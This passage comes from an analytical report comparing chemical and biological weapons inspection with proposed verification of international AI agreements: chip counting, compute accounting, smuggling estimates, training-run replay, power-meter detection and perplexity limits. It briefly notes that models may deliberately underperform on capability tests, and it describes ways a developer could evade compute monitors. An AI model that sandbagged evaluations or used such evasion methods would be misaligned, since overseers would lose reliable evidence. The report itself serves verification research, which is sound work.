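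The reaction may also be less efficient than the company says. A cheat could most easily hide a diversion by understating its efficiency. If the company claimed that a tonne of insecticide takes 0.56 tonnes of precursor, production would account for 280 tonnes and only one tonne would be unaccounted for. Inspectors therefore have to understand the process well enough to challenge that figure. Large plants are even harder to check, because at one that handles 30,000 tonnes a year, the same 1 percent error amounts to 300 tonnes, enough for a substantial arsenal.

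The OPCW seldom draws up a full balance of this kind. Its inspectors come closest at Schedule 2 plants and the few Schedule 1 sites, which together make up about one in twenty of the sites open to inspection. At the others, the treaty's specific aim is to confirm that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, which inspectors can do without accounting for every tonne.

Otherwise the system relies on declarations and trade records. Each state reports how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported and exported, and which countries it traded with, so the OPCW can compare one state's exports with another's imports. The two figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, and states differ in how they count mixtures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relies much more on balances,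 partly because its inspectors deal with far smaller amounts of far more valuable material.

### Cultures that regrow

Weighing living bacteria gives an inspector very little information, because they multiply. With enough nutrients and space, a species that doubles every half hour would double twenty times in ten hours, increasing the culture by a factor of 2^20, or slightly over a million.

Suppose a laboratory's register lists 1,000 vials and an inspector finds 999. Somebody may have dropped the missing vial or taken it to start a weapons programme, and its size doesn't indicate how much agent could be grown from it. Finding all 1,000 wouldn't be reassuring either, because a member of staff could have taken a few cells from one vial and grown them elsewhere.

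Destroying a biological stock proves little for the same reason. A state that secretly keeps a thousandth of its anthrax can regrow the whole stock, whereas a state that keeps a thousandth of a 100-tonne stock of nerve agent has 100 kilograms and needs more precursor to make the rest again.

Even honest owners lose track of samples. The World Health Organization recognizes only two stores of the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, which is not one of them, found six forgotten vials of the virus, apparently from the 1950s.

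Inspectors can still count the growth medium that bacteria feed on, because it does not multiply. In Iraq, a material balance much like the one for the insecticide plant left 17 tonnes of it unaccounted for. But a programme that needed only 50 kilograms could take them from a vaccine company's normal purchases, and no auditor would notice.

### Copies of a model

Model weights are even harder to count than microbes. A line carrying 10 gigabits per second can copy a one-terabyte model (8 × 10^12 bits) in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, and leave the original in place. A bacterial strain can lose some of its potency over many generations, but copies of a file are exact, even when made from other copies.

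Counting copies of the weights wouldn't reveal cheating either. A company that serves a model to millions of people loads the weights onto many groups of chips at once and keeps backups. If an inspector counted 2,000 copies on Monday and 2,001 on Tuesday, the most likely explanation would be that the company had switched on another group of servers. Someone could also have taken a copy off-site without changing the count.

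The alternative is to guard the weights where they are stored. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to stop weights from leaving a data center, combined with close monitoring of what happens inside it. Capping outgoing data at 10 megabits per second would help, because the one-terabyte model would then take more than nine days to transfer, giving the guards time to notice. But a cap wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, and guarding them is pointless if the developer has already published them.

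A copy of a model's weights is of little use without chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them. That is a significant obstacle for a thief working alone but a minor one for a government. A stolen model is therefore somewhat like a seed culture, which has to be grown in a fermenter before it can do harm.

### Chips outlast the work they do

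Nobody can grow a chip like a seed culture or copy it like model weights. Each chip is a single object with a serial number, so counting chips avoids the kind of measurement error that obscured three tonnes of precursor. The number of chips a country has received should exactly equal the number in its data centers, in storage, in transit and in the scrap heap.

Unlike a chemical plant, a data center does not consume its main input. A diverted tonne of precursor can be used only once, to make a limited amount of nerve agent, whereas a thousand diverted H100s could complete six training runs of 10^25 FLOP in five years. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, how long chips last is disputed, but it is generally several years, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. An error in the accounts therefore stays dangerous for years, but inspectors also have years to find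 the missing chips.

What a data center does use up is time on its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and a month has 720 hours:

| Entry for the month | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 |
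| Declared work | − 6,500,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | − 556,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 144,000 |

The remainder, 2 percent of the total, would allow about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, or 2.5 × 10^24 over a year. That is too little for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips and the same 2 percent gap could hide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so large data centers need more precise accounts, just as large chemical plants do. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking such totals with power meters and other sensors. Neither the accounts nor the sensors cover chips that the inspectors do not know about.

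### How many chips have no known owner?

The best public inventory of frontier AI chips comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it covers 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI has traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unidentified owners.

These millions appear to be H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which makes sense only if the total is in the same unit. The difference matters because an inspector would count physical chips, and one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, while many older chips count as less than one.

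The inventory is also an estimate. Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and in most of its ranges for chip sales the high figure is about twice the low one. The inventory covers only the five largest designers of AI chips and does not subtract chips that have worn out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the totals leave out unsold stock, and the figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI often counts a chip as delivered when it reaches the company that assembles the server, which may be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The inventory records who owns each chip, but most frontier developers rent theirs.

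Epoch AI's ownership data run to the end of 2025, when five American companies held 71 percent of the total. Production has since risen sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The page's newer estimate, based on customs and production records, is that about 10 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China. The ownership data had put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, but a treaty could not rely on totals this imprecise.

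To show how exact the accounts would have to be, the table compares the 20.2 million with the number of H100s that a secret two-year project would need at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Size of secret run | H100s needed | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 0.002% |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, or 5 percent of the stock, to remain without a known owner. That is 25 times the number needed for the largest run in the table. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has looked into. An inspectorate with access to the manufacturers' sales records would leave far fewer chips untraced than outside researchers do, but it would have to cut the number by a factor of at least 25 to rule out a hidden run of that size.

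### From factory to data center

Under most proposals, chip tracking would start at the factory. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an inspectorate would track every new AI chip through production, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. It would by default refuse transfers anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory where it could not track the chips.

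Counting chips would require the cooperation of only a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. No part of the chemical industry that the OPCW inspects is nearly as concentrated.

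Some points in this chain are better for counting than others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest American chip designers used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers need them too. But the same companies took about 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging, and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory made in the second half of 2025. An inspector who counts memory therefore has far fewer non-AI buyers to rule out.

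Inspectors can also do a mass balance on memory. Suppose an AI chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers report sending 8.4 million stacks to the packaging plant. The plant reports a million finished chips, which use 8 million stacks, plus 250,000 defective stacks and 50,000 in storage. That leaves 100,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 12,500 undeclared chips. As with the insecticide, a cheat would try to report the diverted stacks as losses, so inspectors would want to see the defective ones.

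Once chips leave the factory, the inspectorate must keep track of where they are. One way Scher and Thiergart discuss is for inspectors to visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could begin this at once if they agreed to admit the inspectors. After the first count, checking a sample would usually be enough. If 400 of a site's 100,000 chips had gone, an inspector who looked for 750 chips chosen at random from the original list would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, unless the owner had replaced the missing chips with convincing dummies.

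The other way is for chips to report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The owner would reveal only a rough location and avoid a visit from inspectors. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors can rely on this method.

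They would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and many small sites may be able to train a model together. Koopmanschap and Barten also have more confidence in tracking than in searching, but they consider only technical feasibility and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's factories.

That omission is serious, because the narrow supply chain runs mainly through the United States and its partners. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, and a Chinese company makes Huawei's processors. Chinese customers also have memory they bought before American controls tightened. Samsung alone sent them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024, enough for 875,000 chips at eight stacks each. An agreement would need to place inspectors in Chinese factories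 as well as Taiwanese ones, and to account for that memory.

### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can control where chips go. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

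Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of chip smuggling. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates only weakly confirm each other, since the top of each range is about ten times the bottom. The second also builds on earlier work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

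The most instructive case is the unfinished mass balance of chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 chips is unexplained, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. American investigators began looking into the company in 2024. No charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

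*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips ended up in China. He says Nvidia did not know. On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling and about the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia designs most of the chips in question and knows its direct customers, so his answer suggests how quickly a manufacturer can lose track of what it sells.

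Public records show only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth.

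Smuggling on this scale is strong evidence against any system that monitors the factories but trusts the buyers. It is weaker evidence against the tracking proposals, because the export controls do not require cameras, repeated counts or a register of serial numbers. China is also not a party to the American rules, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. If China joined an agreement, its government would have to suppress the trade, though a government that wanted to cheat could run the smuggling itself.

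Even a perfect tracking system for chips made after the agreement took effect would miss the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents already smuggled, unless their owners declared them. These chips are scattered among many buyers, but 40,000 of them in one place could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. Inspectors would have to find the smuggled chips or wait several years for them to wear out.

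## What can samples and records prove in a chemical plant, a biological laboratory and a data center?

Inspectors at a site need evidence that does not depend on the owner's word. In a chemical or biological plant, they can swab the equipment and have a laboratory test the samples. In a data center, they would have to rely on stored files, repeated calculations and electricity readings.

### How chemists recognize a nerve agent

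The standard method combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. A chemist dissolves the sample and injects a drop into a hot chamber, where it turns to vapour. Helium carries the vapour through a coiled tube, often 30 metres long and narrower than a pencil lead. The tube's lining holds some compounds back longer than others, so the time each one takes to emerge helps identify it. Electrons then break the compound's molecules into charged fragments, which the spectrometer sorts by mass. Sarin has a molecular mass of 140 and gives its strongest signals at 99, 125 and 81. The chemist compares both the timing and the fragments with a reference library, because an insecticide might match sarin on one but almost never on both.

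Sarin does not last long outdoors, but some of its breakdown products do. Water removes the fluorine and leaves isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which has almost no other source. That acid slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid, which can stay in soil for years but is a weaker clue, because other nerve agents and some flame retardants leave it too. In June 1992 investigators collected soil and bomb fragments from Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked in August 1988. Robin Black and colleagues at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, found breakdown products of mustard gas and sarin in the samples, along with traces of intact sarin. A factory that has washed out its reactors may still have residues in its seals, filters and drains.

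Impurities can also show where an agent came from. After a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, a joint UN and OPCW team compared the sarin's impurities with those in precursor chemicals that Syria had handed over in 2014. The team concluded that the sarin's makers had most likely used precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

### Results that the accused can check

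An accused government may say that the inspectors brought the traces with them or that the laboratory made a mistake. The CWC's procedures address both complaints. The host can keep a portion of every sample and test it independently. The inspectors seal the other portions and record everyone who handles them. The OPCW sends samples for off-site analysis to at least two designated laboratories, which are national laboratories it has approved. It also sends them control samples, some clean and some containing known chemicals, without saying which is which.

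Laboratories qualify for the list through proficiency tests, which the OPCW usually holds twice a year. The organizers add traces of relevant chemicals to materials such as soil or water, and each laboratory has 15 days to identify them, using at least two techniques for each chemical. Missing a chemical lowers the grade, but reporting one that isn't there means failing the test. A laboratory needs at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests.

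Inspectors took samples in only 3 percent of their industry inspections in 2024, and relied on records and what they could see in the rest. A clean sample is limited evidence because it covers only the spot they swabbed and the chemicals the analysts looked for.

### Identifying an organism

Biologists can identify an organism at least as precisely. To culture a sample, they spread it on nutrient jelly and wait for living cells to grow into visible colonies, which takes about a day for anthrax. They can then test the colonies for properties such as antibiotic resistance. Culture finds nothing if a disinfectant has killed the cells. Biologists can also sequence DNA, which may survive in dead cells. They read the order of its chemical letters and can compare the result with known strains to place the organism on a family tree.

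Finding a dangerous organism rarely proves a violation. Anthrax spores can survive for decades in soil where infected livestock died. In October 2003, air monitors in Houston detected DNA from a potential biological weapon, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, but nobody fell ill and officials suspected a natural source. Many laboratories also have a lawful reason to hold such organisms. In the United States, more than 200 organizations have registered to keep dangerous pathogens or toxins, so a positive sample from one of them may only confirm what it has already declared.

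A negative sample also proves little, because the owner can clean the equipment first, as Iraq did at Al Hakam. Companies may refuse to give samples because their strain is a trade secret and can be grown from a few living cells.

Samples from weapons are much more informative than samples from fermenters. Nobody has a civilian reason to put anthrax in a missile, so inspectors who find it there do not have to judge its purpose. Iraq said it had filled five missile warheads with anthrax, but analysts working for the UN inspectors found traces on the remains of at least seven. In July 1998 Iraq changed its figure to 16.

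### What the Sverdlovsk tissue could prove

After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the KGB confiscated the hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. In 1993 they and their colleagues published an analysis of 42 victims. The worst damage was in the lymph nodes of the chest and the tissue around them, as happens when people inhale spores. Tainted meat, the official Soviet explanation, would normally have damaged the gut first. The tissue was therefore strong evidence against the Soviet account, but it could not show where the spores had come from.

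Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had once found the tainted-meat explanation plausible, led a team that answered that question by interviewing survivors and victims' families and mapping where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that on 2 April 1979 most of them had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military plant. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. The team estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores.

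Genetic tests added less. In 1998 Paul Jackson and colleagues reported several strains in tissue from 11 victims, which suggested that somebody had mixed them. In 2016 Jason Sahl and colleagues sequenced bacterial DNA from two victims and found a close relative of a Russian vaccine strain. It showed no sign of genetic engineering and looked like an ordinary wild strain from Russia. Nobody could have told from the sequence alone whether the bacteria came from a weapons plant or an infected cow.

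None of this evidence showed how much anthrax the plant had made or why. A leak from a laboratory doing permitted defensive work could have killed people in the same way. Proof of an offensive programme came from defectors and from Yeltsin's admission.

### Fixing a training run's records in advance

A training run leaves records too. Developers regularly save snapshots, which are full copies of the weights, so they can resume after a breakdown. They also keep logs of the data and settings they used. But these are ordinary files, and a dishonest developer could edit them before inspectors arrive.

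Inspectors can use a cryptographic hash to detect whether a developer has altered a file since recording it. The hash is a calculation that turns any file, even a two-terabyte model, into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The developer can send the inspectorate a fingerprint each time it saves a snapshot and keep the file itself secret. If it later hands over an altered file, the fingerprint will not match. This works much like the seal on a chemical sample, but it does not show that the records were true in the first place, because a developer can invent a log and then hash it.

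### Repeating part of the run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test whether the records are true. He built on proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to let developers prove they trained a model themselves. In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips, and the developer must show which training run each one belongs to.

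The inspectors then pick a random segment between two snapshots. The developer supplies the first snapshot, the training data for that segment and the code. The inspectors repeat the training on chips they trust and compare the result with the second snapshot.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the segments, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is 0.95^*n*, so 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That holds whether the run has 1,000 segments or 100,000, but the resources needed are very different. The table assumes a run of 10^26 FLOP, a model with one trillion weights, and inspectors with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed.

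| Segments in the run | Time to repeat 59 of them | Storage for all the snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly six months | 2 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 41 hours | 200 petabytes |

In practice the snapshots would need even more storage, because the developer must also save the temporary values that guide the training.

When inspectors repeat a computation, the result will rarely match the original exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences, which a cheat can exploit. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could fool proof-of-learning by constructing false snapshots within the permitted error, with less work than honest training.

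A successful check shows that the declared work took place, but it does not rule out undeclared work. The fingerprints that chips record can help rule out undeclared work only if the owner cannot tamper with the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that no monitoring software yet meets this standard. An electricity meter on the incoming cable would avoid the tampering problem, because inspectors could install and seal it themselves.

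### Recognizing training by its rhythm

Chips that train a model together draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and they usually repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter at the entrance to a data center could detect that rhythm. They simulated a site where one main job, either training or answering questions, used 90 percent of the computing power and eight small training or fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. Their program divided each five-minute reading into overlapping 16-second pieces and looked for a rhythm that persisted across them, even if it slowly sped up or slowed down.

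When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected it in at least 96 percent of the readings, with false alarms in 1 percent. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looked for a fixed rhythm, fell from 98 percent to 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle by an extreme amount. At best, it hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute readings. But over a whole day the program still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small experiments, training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

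If each five-minute reading had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, every honest site would produce about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to use the daily test. Across 1,000 sites, that test would produce about one false alarm a day. Inspectors could probably investigate that many, whereas a biological inspectorate would struggle with hundreds of innocent sites under suspicion.

These results are promising but come entirely from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues point out that any other load with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm, and that enough energy storage could smooth the power draw and erase the signal. They did not test training methods without a regular, synchronized cycle. The test is most useful at a site that has declared no large training run. At a site that trains models openly, inspectors would expect the rhythm and would still need to know which model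 the chips were training.

### How much work can a power reading hide?

In their other paper, the same three researchers examine how much extra computation a developer could hide within a site's total electricity use. On an Nvidia A100 chip, they found that changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the numbers themselves altered it by a factor of almost two. A developer could therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the electricity it saved on secret work, and the meter would show a normal total.

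Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity. It costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Secret work with 8-bit numbers can cost as little as 0.51. Using the paper's formula and measurements, the most secret work that inspectors could not rule out, as a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity, is the smaller of:

- electricity limit: *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26
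- time limit: 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when it does no declared work. The time limit has a factor of two because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits equal about 1.16. A chip that was officially 42 percent busy could then be doing more secret work than it could do at full capacity in 16-bit.

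That figure is an upper limit that assumes every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. Inspectors could lower the limit to 0.059 with the strictest extra conditions, which include repeating the declared work under the same operating conditions.

If the 5.9 percent share also applied to H100s, a data center with 100,000 of them could hide about 1.8 × 10^26 operations a year, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. The rhythm test might also miss a run that small, because the researchers mixed training with other work only until it made up 20 percent of the site's AI power. Their energy measurements came from A100s in a laboratory, and they assumed a perfect meter and honest declarations of the work that did run.

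Inspectors could narrow this gap by monitoring the network. Groups of chips that train copies of the same model must combine their adjustments to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, this means about two terabytes per exchange. Groups that separately answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore use a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, to detect supposedly separate groups training together. But a cheat could keep the traffic low by using methods such as DiLoCo, which make these exchanges much less frequent.

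### Does one model descend from another?

Inspectors who have a model may need to know where it came from. For example, a developer may say it trained the model from scratch, while the inspectors suspect it modified a banned one. Training normally starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights. A fine-tuned model's weights usually differ only slightly from those of the original model.

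*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models are related. Many of a model's internal units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing its answers. The tester makes 99 shuffled copies of the first model, then compares the original and each copy with the second model. If the two models are unrelated, the original has a 1 percent chance of being the closest match. A dishonest developer could hide a relationship by shuffling the units, so the paper also describes a test that does not depend on the order of the units.

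An inspector without access to the weights can compare two models' answers to judge whether one model descends from the other. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues did this in 2025 with more than 600 small public models. They identified 80 to 90 percent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of their identifications were correct.

Distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate an old one's answers, is harder to detect. The new model's weights start from different random numbers, so comparing them with the old model's reveals nothing. Similar answers do not prove distillation either, because both developers may have used the same training text. As with the Sverdlovsk strain, inspectors may be able to show that two models are related without learning who created the new one or why.

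### Which substance, which organism, which computation?

The tests answer different questions, and an inspector has to rule out a different innocent explanation in each case.

| Test | Question it can answer | Possible innocent explanation | How a cheat could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical analysis | Which substance is present? | A permitted product with the same breakdown product | Make the agent at another site |
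| Culture or sequencing | Which organism is present, and what is it related to? | A natural source or permitted research | Clean the equipment |
| Repeating a training segment | Did the declared computation run? | Rounding differences | Leave the secret run undeclared |
| Power readings | Does the site's main job have the rhythm of training? | Another load with the same rhythm | Smooth the power with batteries |
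| Lineage test | Does one model descend from another? | Both developers started from the same public model | Distil the model |

A positive chemical sample is the strongest evidence in the table, because a chemical plant has almost no lawful reason to contain sarin. If the rule is a compute threshold, repeating a segment of a training run could give similarly strong evidence that the developer lied about the run, since the inspector would not need to judge why the model was trained.

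### Does any test show that a model is dangerous?

Chemists already know how dangerous sarin is when they find it in a sample, but an inspector who confirms the size of an AI training run still does not know what the model can do. Developers test this by giving models difficult tasks, such as breaking into a computer system. A model that succeeds clearly has that ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or it may have deliberately done badly.

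In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability. A model predicts text by giving each possible next word a probability, and perplexity measures how uncertain it was about the words that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the three words that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

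On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for a shared metric in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

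One advantage of measuring perplexity is that inspectors would not need to agree on a list of dangerous tasks. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a limit on FLOP misses. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had set aside for testing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

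But OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the measurement misses whatever the model gains from later reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his first objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. The figures are from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

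| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, because a high loss is poor evidence that a model is not capable, even though a low loss is good evidence that it is.

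Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Hashed snapshots would help, because inspectors could confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer went on to train.

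Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between developers, who test on different text and divide it into different units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily solve this with a shared set of test texts. Despite the weaknesses of a perplexity limit, they support it as one part of a wider agreement.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside the loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies and check the measurements, because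 outsiders cannot use many of the most capable models.

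## Does inspection give away too many secrets?

An inspector who repeats part of a training run needs the developer's code, data and weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal. Chemical and biological inspections pose a milder version of this problem, as does counting missiles on a military base.

### How openness can prevent an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because inspections can reveal too much. A visit to confirm that a base contains no banned missiles may also show the visitors how to attack it. Without this risk, rivals should be able to agree on limits, inspect each other to verify them, and save both sides the expense of an arms race.

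In their model, inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it. But they must not learn so much that their own government would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it knows.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose that a state gains 30 points if it cheats successfully and loses 20 if it is caught. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, the state expects to gain from cheating whenever 30 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 20 × *p*, or when *p* is below 60 percent. Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of success would expose enough weak points to tempt the rival to attack. No level of inspection could then deter cheating without tempting an attack. If the host could cover its most sensitive equipment without hiding banned weapons, the upper limit might rise to 70 percent,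 and any detection probability between 60 and 70 percent would meet both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, kept obstructing UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. His obstruction then helped convince other governments that he still had weapons. The explanation fits the later years better than the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding what it had done at Al Hakam.

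Between the world wars, France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which each navy could count using spies.

### Which technologies make the trade-off worst?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the severity of the problem to two features of a technology, its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is low if the civilian and military versions look alike, if people develop and deploy them in similar ways, or if an owner can quickly convert one into the other. Inspectors then need to see more. Integration is high if a technology is cheap and has many uses, which means inspectors learn more about other things while they look. Combining high and low levels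 of each feature produces four zones.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate (6 episodes, including nuclear technology) |
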